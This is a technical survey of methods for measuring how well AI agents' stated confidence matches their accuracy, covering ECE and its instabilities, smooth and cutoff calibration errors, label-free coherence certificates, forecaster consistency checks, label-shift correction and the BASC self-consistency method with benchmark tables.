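A change of one percentage point in an agent's confidence can make ECE and AUROC jump while the Brier score and log loss hardly change. The jump in AUROC is expected, because AUROC uses only the order of the answers. The jump in ECE is awkward, because most people would say that the agent is about as well calibrated as before.

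Sorting answers into bins by confidence does not make expected calibration error (ECE) stable, because the result can depend on the number of bins. Suppose half of an agent's answers have confidence 0.49 and are all right, while the other half have confidence 0.51 and are all wrong. With five equal bins, all the answers fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0. With ten bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups and the binned ECE is 0.51. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that the result can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. It also cites two earlier studies of real models in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models looked better calibrated.

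Errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. Confidence is off by 10 percentage points in each half, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the measured gap is zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can jump when an agent's answers change only slightly, and so can lower bounds on it that are proved without labels. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) studies how large an ECE one can prove from an agent's answers to logically related questions. In one of its examples, an arbitrarily small change in the answers raises the best provable lower bound from 0 to above 0.25, and rounding the answers to two decimals returns it to 0.

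### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues proposed to measure how far an agent's confidences are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated agent:

$$\text{distance from calibration} = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \text{average of } |g(x) - c(x)|,$$

where c(x) is the agent's confidence in case x and g(x) is the calibrated agent's. For the agent that says 0.49 and 0.51, the nearest calibrated agent says 0.5 every time, so the distance is 0.01. For the ten answers at 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.05, the same as the ECE. The agent's average confidence there is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.70. A calibrated agent's average confidence must equal its accuracy, so none can be closer than 0.05, and the one that says 0.8 and 0.6 is exactly that close.

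Calibration distance is hard to compute because it depends on which cases a calibrated agent could tell apart, and a list of confidences and labels doesn't contain that information. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method. It also proves that the number of labelled cases needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

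The smooth calibration error is a practical substitute. The evaluator looks for the weights w that best expose the agent's errors:

$$\text{smooth calibration error} = \max_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(c_i)\,(y_i-c_i).$$

The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and any two weights may not differ by more than their confidences do. Without the second condition, the evaluator could give a weight of +1 to the answers at 0.49 and −1 to those at 0.51, and the result would equal the ECE, 0.51. With it, those two weights can differ by at most 0.02, so the result is about 0.005.

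Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the observed confidences and labels. The true distance may be larger than this lower bound, up to four times the bound's square root. If the bound is 0.0001, the true distance could be as high as 0.04. They also prove that no measure based only on confidences and labels can avoid a gap of this kind.

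Evaluators who prefer bins can add the width of the widest bin to the binned ECE to get an upper bound on the distance. For the agent that reports 0.49 and 0.51, five bins give 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 and ten bins give 0.51 + 0.1 = 0.61. Both bounds are valid but loose, since bins of width 0.02, placed so that both values share one, give 0.02.

Another approach replaces bins with a moving average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes SmoothECE, which averages the gaps between outcome and confidence over nearby confidences, weighted by a bell curve. The method sets the bell curve's width equal to the resulting SmoothECE, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The same smoothing turns the bars of a reliability diagram into a curve, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) draws such a curve from pseudo-labels instead of real labels.

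The choice between ECE and distance matters less when the confidence values an agent uses are further apart. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that if the values are at least b apart, the ECE is at most (1 + b)/b times the distance. For an agent that states only multiples of 10%, this factor is 11. For values 0.02 apart it is 51, which equals the ratio of 0.51 to 0.01 in the example.

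### Can a measure be both estimable and useful for decisions?

Even when an agent's distance from calibration is small, a user who acts on its confidence can make bad decisions. Suppose a user accepts an answer if the confidence is at least 0.5. If the agent reports 0.49 when it is right and 0.51 when it is wrong, this user accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a forecast puts the chance of rain at 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on wet ones. Anyone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% carries it on every dry day and no wet ones. Decisions switch abruptly at a threshold, so a measure that changes gradually with the confidence can miss large losses. In this respect, the jump in ECE is a useful warning of such losses.

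Rossellini and colleagues turned this into two requirements. A measure is testable if we can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable. In a choice between two actions, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from taking the confidence at face value exceeds the expected loss from using the best possible correction by at most the ECE. But ECE isn't testable in general. Distance from calibration is testable, at least approximately, but it isn't actionable.

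ECE is hard to estimate because it requires the success rate at each exact confidence. If only one answer has a confidence of 0.4137, the observed success rate at that value is either 0 or 1. For a perfectly calibrated agent whose confidences are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, an evaluator who didn't use bins would compute an ECE of about 0.48 however large the sample, although the true ECE is 0.

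No estimator removes the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows this for the squared form of ECE. If an agent's confidences can take any value in a range around 0.5, then for every estimator and every sample size there is some population for which the average estimate is off by at least 0.125. This limit does not apply to an agent that uses only a few confidence values, because each value then comes with many answers.

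Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For every interval of confidence, the evaluator adds up the differences between outcome and confidence for the answers in that interval, divides by the total number of answers, and takes the absolute value. The largest result is the error. It is 0.05 for the ten answers and 0.255 for the agent at 0.49 and 0.51, so it detects the dangerous case. Evaluators can estimate it from data, and it limits how much a user loses compared with using the best correction that keeps the confidences in order.

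The paper defends the restriction to such corrections as common sense, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In 100 simulated data sets, low ECE and low cutoff error went with small avoidable losses, whereas the distance from calibration was only noisily, and sometimes negligibly, related to those losses.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that some wider classes of corrections also work, as long as each correction crosses any given threshold only a limited number of times. Allowing every smooth correction makes the loss impossible to estimate from any fixed number of cases. This is surprising because smooth weights make the smooth calibration error easy to estimate. The difference is that a smooth correction can cross a decision threshold repeatedly by tiny amounts, and each crossing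 reverses the decision.

In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that restricting the corrections is arbitrary and misses some kinds of miscalibration. In their experiments, the cutoff error stopped tracking losses when the best correction did not preserve order. They also prove that, when users take every digit of the confidence at face value, no measure can both limit every user's loss and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated agent grows.

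Their way out is to change what the user does. The user rounds each confidence to a coarse grid before acting, going up or down at random so that the average stays the same. If a user of the agent at 0.49 and 0.51 rounds to tenths, both values become 0.5 nine times in ten. With the rule "accept at 0.5 or above", the user now makes the right choice in 45% of cases instead of none. (If the agent had said 0.5 throughout, it would have been 50%.)

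The soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) also determines how finely the user should round confidence values. If SCDL is 0.02, for example, the user rounds to multiples of 1/64 and loses at most 0.08 on decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Halving the error in estimating SCDL takes about four times as many cases, compared with about eight times as many for binned ECE with the best choice of bins.

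Adding noise to the confidence works in a similar way. Hartline and colleagues prove that if an agent's distance from calibration is ε, suitable noise reduces its ECE to the order of √ε. They also prove that no method of adjusting each confidence separately can do better in general. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a related guarantee for decisions based on the noisy confidences, and shows that without noise the worst possible loss can occur even when the smooth error is arbitrarily small.

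Chatterjee and Barber leave the user's behaviour unchanged and make an assumption about the agent instead. Their rankECE sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies neighbouring differences, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so the expected product is close to the squared calibration gap at that confidence. Apart from sampling error, rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE. It is much smaller only if the gap changes sharply between neighbouring confidences, which they consider unlikely in standard classifiers.

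Whether they are right about language models has to be tested, and most of the impossibility results concern worst cases that a real agent may never resemble. Rounding seems safer where it is available, because the user controls it and it doesn't depend on how the agent's errors behave.

### Trusting the number, ranking by it or acting on it

If the question is whether to believe an agent when it says 80%, the reliability diagram is the best place to start, because it shows where the errors are and in which direction. For an agent that uses a few round numbers, ECE with one bin per number is a good summary. For one that uses a continuous range, the smooth calibration error or SmoothECE is safer, since neither depends on where someone put the bin boundaries. (Small samples and noisy labels distort all of these measures.)

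Reviewers who check the least confident answers first need confidence scores only to rank the answers correctly, so they can use AUROC. Lin and colleagues warn that output length can distort it. If long answers are more often wrong, a signal that mostly reflects length will seem to detect errors. Lin and colleagues also describe the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted. In the ten-answer example, accepting only the answers at 0.9 gives an error rate of 20%, and accepting all ten gives 30%. A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of answers can use this curve, but not AUROC, to estimate how many errors they will miss.

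For decisions, the best measure is the net gain from the rule the user intends to follow. Suppose accepting a right answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 6, so accepting is worthwhile only above a confidence of about 0.86. The user accepts the five answers at 0.9, expecting to gain an average of 0.3, but loses an average of 0.4 because only four are right. Rejecting all ten would have been better. If accepting a wrong answer lost only 1, the threshold would be 0.5, and the user would accept all ten answers whether the agent reported 0.9 or 0.8. The ECE is 0.05 in both cases, but the miscalibration leads to a bad decision only when the threshold lies between the stated confidence and the true success rate.

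When the evaluator doesn't know what users will do with the confidence, SCDL covers any decision with bounded payoffs, as long as users round the confidence as it prescribes. The cutoff error covers users who won't round, but only against corrections that keep the confidences in the same order. The Brier score and log loss are good defaults for comparing two confidence methods on the same set of answers, because they reflect both calibration and discrimination. Log loss suits cases where a confident mistake would be disastrous, although a single wrong answer given 100% confidence makes the loss infinite, regardless of the other answers.

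## Can calibration be checked without the right answers?

Without labels, an evaluator sees only the questions, the agent's answers and its confidences. A well-calibrated agent and a badly calibrated one could produce the same outputs. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) formalizes this as an impossibility theorem. The published proof contains a mistake, but a small correction is enough to prove a slightly weaker theorem.

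### The same outputs with two answer keys

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 unrelated questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. If 800 of the answers are right, its ECE is 0. If none are right, its ECE is 0.8. The agent's outputs are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the answer key, so a method that uses no labels returns the same estimate in both. An estimate of 0.1 would be off by 0.7 in the second case. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4, which is off by 0.4 in both.

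The same comparison works for any set of confidences. One world makes the agent calibrated and the other makes it wrong every time, so its ECE is either 0 or its mean confidence, and

$$\text{worst-case error of any label-free estimate} \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{mean confidence}.$$

If an agent's mean confidence is below 0.5, a world in which it is always right gives a larger bound. The worst-case error is therefore never below 0.25.

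Wang's Theorem 7 gives a bound of 0.5 if the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as fast as confidence does. The proof compares a calibrated world with one in which accuracy exceeds confidence by 1 at every level of confidence. The second world is possible only if the agent's confidence is always 0, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. At 80% confidence, for example, the gap can be at most 0.2. The argument becomes sound if the second world is replaced with one in which the agent is never right, but the bound then drops from 0.5 to half the mean confidence.

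The repaired theorem still rules out a lot. Asking more questions doesn't help, and neither does sampling each answer many times. A second model acting as judge would give the same verdicts in both worlds if it too saw only the questions and answers. (The rest of Wang's paper is mostly about how many labels a check of calibration needs.)

Wang also says the theorem shows that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration, which is a much stronger claim than a worst-case bound. Such a bound means that no method works in every conceivable world, and those worlds include one where the agent gets everything wrong. Someone who knows that the agent usually names capital cities correctly can rule out that world for questions about capitals.

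The paper's own data show that confidence predicts correctness. On 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.95 for three models. Wang's empirical claim is that confidence doesn't predict the *size* of the calibration gap, and most of the correlations that tested this were not statistically significant. However, each correlation compares only a few bins of answers with similar confidence. The published significance levels imply that some use only three bins, which gives them little chance of detecting a relationship.

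### What contradictory answers give away

The argument about two worlds assumes that the agent's answers could be right or wrong in any combination. That assumption fails for logically related questions. For example, if someone asks about a claim and its negation, exactly one of the two is true.

Suppose an agent gives an average probability of 0.6 to a set of claims and also 0.6 to their negations. If 60% of the claims are true, its probabilities for the negations are too high by 0.2 on average. If half of them are true, it is too high by 0.1 on both sets. Writing t for the share of claims that are true, the average gap is

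$$\tfrac12\,|0.6-t| + \tfrac12\,|0.6-(1-t)| \ \ge\ 0.1$$

for every possible t. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall frequency, so the agent's ECE, averaged over the two sets, is at least 0.1 whatever the truth is.

This bound doesn't identify which set of answers is at fault. The probabilities for the claims could be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the negations, or the other way round. Kato proves that an evaluator can't establish an error in one chosen question without some assumption about the others, however many related questions the evaluator adds. The probabilities stated for a single question can never be refuted if its answer is neither certain nor impossible, because the outcomes could always behave like coins with exactly those probabilities.

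The contradiction must be in the averages, because a calibrated agent can contradict itself on every case. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and an agent is always certain and correct when asked "Is this spam?" but always answers 0.5 when asked "Is this legitimate?" Both sets of answers are calibrated, yet the two probabilities for each email sum to either 0.5 or 1.5. An audit that counted contradictions would flag every email and wrongly suggest that the agent was miscalibrated.

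Kato applies this to the documentation for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for questions about a text. The documentation called the model calibrated, but it also showed a question and its negation whose probabilities summed to 1.19, and it warned users not to expect arithmetic to hold between separate questions. One such pair is compatible with calibration, but if the sum averaged 1.19 over many texts, the average ECE of the two questions would have to be at least 0.095.

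An agent can be coherent and still miscalibrated. One that says 0.9 for "spam" and 0.1 for "legitimate" about every email never contradicts itself, but if only 30% of emails are spam, both answers are off by 0.6. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) mentions a coherent forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. A coherence check can therefore prove that an agent is miscalibrated, but not that it is calibrated.

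### Betting against the agent without seeing outcomes

Treating each probability as the price of a bet helps us find the largest error we can prove from a set of answers. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. Someone who buys a bet on each range for a total of 0.7833 and sells a bet on the combined range for 0.8167 keeps the difference of about 0.033 wherever the return falls, because the payouts cancel.

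Kato connects such profits to calibration error. For each case, a bettor buys or sells up to one unit on each question at the agent's prices. Nobody reveals the outcomes, so the bettor records the result from whichever logically possible world would be worst. Averaged over many cases, and over the questions in the set,

$$\text{profit in the worst world} \ \le\ \text{profit in the real world} \ \le\ \text{calibration error}.$$

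The first inequality holds because the real world can't be worse than the worst one, and the second because bets at calibrated prices break even on average. A positive profit in the worst world is therefore a lower bound on the calibration error, which Kato calls a certificate. If the answers take finitely many values, the best such bettor's profit is also what Kato calls a sharp bound, the largest that anyone could prove from the answers and the logic alone.

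What kind of calibration the bound refers to depends on what the bettor may look at when choosing a stake:

- At the mean stage, the stake on a question is the same for every case. The profit bounds the gap between average confidence and overall frequency, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.6.
- At the marginal stage, the stake may depend on the agent's answer to that question. The profit bounds the ordinary ECE, averaged over the questions.
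- At the joint stage, the stake may depend on all the agent's answers about the case. The profit bounds a stricter error, which compares confidence with frequency among cases that received the same combination of answers.

Kato's main example fits the spam filter if we add two more kinds of email. All four kinds are equally common.

| Answer to "spam?" | Answer to "legitimate?" | Sum | Worst-world profit, marginal stage | Worst-world profit, joint stage |
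|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Average 0.5 | Average 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

The averages are coherent, so the mean stage gives a bound of zero. The first two rows show why the other stages differ. To profit, the bettor has to buy both bets on the first kind of email for 0.50 and collect 1, and sell both bets on the second kind for 1.50 and pay out 1. A bettor at the marginal stage can't do both, because the answer to "legitimate?" is 0.50 for both kinds, so the stake on it has to be the same. An evaluator who measured how far each pair of answers was from coherence would get 0.1875, three times the ECE that the evaluator can prove from these answers.

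The same theorem covers two predictors that answer one question, where *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) calls the absence of such profits mutual calibration.

### A bound that doesn't jump

The sharp marginal bound, like ECE, can jump after a tiny change in the answers. With only the first two kinds of email, the spam filter answers "legitimate?" with 0.50 every time, and the bound is 0. If those answers change to 0.499 for the first kind and 0.501 for the second, the bettor can tell the two kinds apart by that answer alone. The bettor then buys at 0.499 and sells at 0.501, and the bound rises to 0.2505.

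Kato's remedy is to limit how quickly the stake may change as the answer changes. If the stake may change at most H times as fast as the answer, the bound can move by at most 1 + H times the average change in the answers. With H = 5, changing every answer by 0.01 moves the bound by 0.06 at most. (With H = 1, the bettor's stakes follow the same rule as the weights in the smooth calibration error.)

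The stable bound can be much smaller than the sharp one. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the stable bound with H = 5 is only about 0.001. Kato proves that every bound that changes continuously with the answers will sometimes be an arbitrarily small fraction of the sharp bound. But for any H above zero, the stable bound is positive whenever the sharp bound is. Limiting the stakes therefore never eliminates a refutation, though a very small bound may take an enormous number of cases to detect.

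### Seven certificates from real predictors

With a finite sample, the bettor could mistake accidental patterns for profit. Kato prevents this by fixing the stakes for each case before looking at the agent's answers to it, using only what the bettor learned from earlier cases. The certificate is the level of average profit that chance can't plausibly explain. It remains valid even if the evaluator checks it repeatedly and stops at any time.

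Kato tried this on two public collections of texts, news articles in four topics and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The predictors were Jev, a smaller open decision model called Eikos-4B, the general language model that Eikos was built from, and an older type of text classifier. For each news article, a predictor had to choose among the four topics and also say, topic by topic, how likely the article was to belong to it and how likely not to. Kato chose the settings on 200 separate texts and registered them before collecting the main data. The results were:

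| Predictor | News articles | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not collected |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (base model of Eikos) | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (classifier) | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven certificates are positive, and each became positive after between 170 and 1,580 texts. If the texts are independent draws from the same source, the chance that any of the seven overstates the true error is at most 5%. The eighth pair is missing because it failed a criterion that Kato had set in advance for the 200 trial texts.

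The value of 0.185 means that the base model's ECE on news articles, averaged over the questions with fixed weights, was at least 0.185. Because both collections have labels, Kato could also estimate the ECE directly. Each estimate was higher than its certificate, as it should be, since the certificate is a lower bound. The certificates, which need no labels, were between about half and nine tenths of the estimates.

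Varying the stake from text to text helped little here, however. A bettor who used the same stake for every text got a slightly higher certificate in five of the seven cases and a lower one in only one. The method could prove little about these predictors beyond the fact that their average probabilities didn't add up, which an evaluator could check with a spreadsheet.

A certificate is also reliable only if the logic behind it is correct. In one of Kato's simulations, the evaluator omits one possible label, and a perfectly calibrated predictor receives a positive certificate. If the world changes so that the agent's same answers are wrong more often, the certificate does not change.

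### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Such checks are useful for forecasting because the outcomes may be years away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forecaster's consistency predicts its later accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions had known outcomes from after the models' training data ended. A language model then generated related questions for ten kinds of check, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

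One of their measures of inconsistency is again a guaranteed trading profit, but against a market whose prices respond logarithmically to trades, so contradictions near 0 or 1 count for more. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 are off by 0.10 and allow a profit of about 0.010. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are off by the same amount but allow a profit of about 0.057. A forecaster fails a check if the profit is 0.01 or more.

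The table shows five of the ten checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The correlations are between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores, so a high value means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | What has to hold | o1-mini failures, site questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
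| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for a reworded question | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

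The 0.92 is the highest of forty correlations in the paper (ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions), so it is probably too high, as the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be. Still, the conditional check did well on both measures and both sets of questions, and its lowest correlation was 0.69. One reason may be that it is hard to pass by habit. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

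Some of the correlation exists simply because better models are better at both tasks. As a comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam and got 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency measure did only a little better than that. (Their other measure, which counts how many standard deviations the answers are from consistency, reached 0.85 and 0.66.)

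Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in a narrower setting. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a stock's next-day return, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. However, some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect their Brier scores.

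In the same experiments, irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's answers about ten times as incoherent. Adding a current headline about the company also increased incoherence, even though a headline may be useful evidence. So a forecaster with more information can contradict itself more. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested, but its checks were easier. One tested whether a model gives bitcoin a higher probability of passing $200,000 than $220,000.

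These studies compare consistency with the Brier score, which depends on discrimination as well as calibration. They also compare different forecasters, so they don't show that making one forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini by adjusting its answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecaster did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The researchers still published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, to compare forecasters before then.

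Kato cites a mathematical result that this sort of repair, moving a set of answers to the nearest coherent set, never makes the total Brier score worse, whatever the truth. If an agent gives 0.6 to a claim and to its negation, changing both to 0.5 lowers the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The guarantee does not cover individual answers, though. If the claim is true, its own score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. The repair can also increase ECE.

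In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured how much such repairs help. Their forecaster, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, gave inconsistent answers. Moving its answers to the nearest coherent set removed every contradiction and improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. Averaging ten repeated forecasts of each question improved the score by 6.6% but left many contradictions. The largest improvement, 9.3%, came from a second model that read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions and revised the probabilities, though Yuan and colleagues had trained this model on the outcomes of earlier questions. Without the written reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%. Removing contradictions seems to help a little, but most of the gain came from additional information.

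### Knowing how the scores behave when the answer is known

An evaluator whose outside knowledge rules out most of the possible worlds can do more than refute calibration. For example, scientists testing whether an effect exists report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect. They rarely learn whether the effect was real, but they know that when there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

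*Calibration without labels in multiple testing* uses this to replace the missing labels. Suppose there are 10,000 tests and no effect exists in about 70% of them. An even spread would put 1% of those 7,000 tests, or 70, between p = 0.01 and p = 0.02. If 200 tests actually fall in that range, about 35% of them are cases with no effect. Anyone who read a p-value of 0.015 as a 1.5% chance of no effect would be badly overconfident. The paper's pseudo-labels do this calculation for the gap between each p-value and the next smaller one:

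$$\text{pseudo-label} = \text{number of tests} \times \text{share with no effect} \times \text{gap}.$$

A single pseudo-label is very noisy and can exceed 1, but the average of many pseudo-labels approaches the average of the real labels. The evaluator can therefore use pseudo-labels to draw an ordinary reliability diagram.

The paper applies the method to about 27,000 tests from 18 psychology and neuroscience journals. Both p-values and q-values, a popular alternative that accounts for the number of tests, were severely miscalibrated as probabilities of no effect. Recalibrated scores appeared close to calibrated on held-out tests, but that check also used pseudo-labels. The assumption that p-values are evenly spread when there is no effect is also doubtful for published results. If journals prefer significant findings, small p-values are overrepresented among tests of effects that don't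 exist, and the method would understate how many findings are false.

For most agents there is no theory of how confidence behaves on wrong answers, but an evaluator may have been able to measure it elsewhere. Suppose a hospital has labelled records from a year when half the patients tested had flu, and this year 80% do. If symptoms are as common as before among patients with flu, and among patients without it, then only the frequency of flu has changed. Statisticians call this label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses the same change in frequencies to show that a perfectly calibrated classifier can need correction after the shift. By Bayes' rule, symptoms that meant a 0.5 probability of flu in the first year now mean a probability of 0.8.

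The evaluator can work out without new labels that 80% of patients now have flu. If the classifier used to flag 90% of flu patients and 20% of the others, and it now flags 76% of everyone, then the share q with flu satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.76, so q = 0.8.

In 2024, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, extended this reasoning to an estimate of calibration error. For patients with a score near z, the estimated frequency of flu is

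$$\frac{\text{new frequency of flu}}{\text{old frequency of flu}} \times \frac{\text{share of old patients with flu and a score near } z}{\text{share of new patients with a score near } z}.$$

If 10% of the old patients had flu and a score near 0.5, and 20% of the new patients have such a score, the estimate is 1.6 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.8, so the calibration gap at that score is 0.3. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true error as both samples grow. When they used it to recalibrate image and text classifiers, the calibration error was lower than or about equal to that of the best competing method.

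The proof requires symptoms to stay the same among patients with flu and among those without it. Suppose a bad cold is also going around, and the classifier flags 62% of the patients without flu instead of 20%. It would then flag 76% of everyone even if only half of them had flu, and the hospital would raise its probabilities for the flagged patients when it should lower them. The hospital can't distinguish the two explanations from the flagged share alone, but it could by testing a random sample of the new patients.

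## When does an agent's agreement with itself track correctness?

Checks for contradictions need related questions, and the correction for label shift needs labelled cases from an earlier period. An agent that has neither can still answer a question a second time and see whether it gets the same answer. For a question x and an answer a, self-consistency is

$$s(x,a) = \Pr(A' \equiv a \mid x),$$

where A′ is a new, independent answer from the same agent and ≡ means that the two answers amount to the same thing. For a maths problem, a program can simply compare the final results. For free text, a common rule is that two answers match if each implies the other.

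Estimating self-consistency precisely takes many answers to every question. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel describe BASC, a method that needs fewer. It can work with only two answers per question during the agent's setup, and it needs one per question after that.

### Learning from pairs of answers

BASC works as follows:

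1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled questions of the kind the model will face.
2. Draw one answer to each question and compute a raw score for it, such as the average probability of its tokens.
3. Draw a second answer to each question, and record B = 1 if the two answers agree and B = 0 if they don't.
4. Fit a curve from the raw score to the rate of agreement, on the condition that the curve never falls as the score rises.
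5. From then on, draw one answer to each new question, compute its score and read the confidence off the curve.

One pair of answers tells us little about its own question. If the self-consistency of the first answer is 0.7, B is still either 0 or 1. But the second answer agrees with the first with probability 0.7, so the average value of B is exactly 0.7. In other words, B is an unbiased observation of self-consistency. Averaging over all the questions with the same raw score U preserves this:

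$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U],$$

where S is the self-consistency of the first answer. If 1,000 questions have a raw score near 0.8 and the two answers agree on 650 of them, the average self-consistency of those first answers is about 0.65, even though nobody knows it for any single question.

The curve-fitting method is called isotonic regression. Suppose four equally large groups of questions, in order of rising score, have agreement rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The drop from 0.6 to 0.5 breaks the condition that confidence must never fall as the score rises, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a confidence of 0.55.

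The raw score can also come from a small classifier. Zollo and colleagues train one to predict whether further answers will agree with a given answer, using the model's internal state at the end of that answer. They then fit the curve on a separate set of questions. Without this second step, the average calibration error was about twice as high.

They prove that, whatever the raw score, the calibration error relative to self-consistency approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The guaranteed rate is slow. Halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many questions, and the bound is loose at the sample sizes they used. A user also cares about correctness, not self-consistency. If Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then at any reported confidence C,

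$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C]-C\bigr| \ \le\ \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C]-C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

Suppose the answers with a confidence of 0.90 have an average self-consistency of 0.88, and 70% of them are correct. The first term on the right is then 0.02 and the second is 0.18, which add up to the calibration gap of 0.20. More unlabelled questions can shrink the first term but can't shrink or even reveal the second, because the agreement data would be the same if 88% of the answers were correct.

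### How BASC did on nine reasoning models

The size of the second term in practice has to be measured. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All nine attempted two sets of maths problems, and six also answered three sets of science and trivia questions, which makes 36 combinations of model and task. Each task had 1,000 questions, 400 for calibration and 600 for testing.

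| Method | ECE | ECE, maths | ECE, science and trivia | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC, learned score, 2 answers per question | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| BASC, learned score, 5 answers per question | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
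| 100 extra answers to every test question | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same two stages, trained with labels | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

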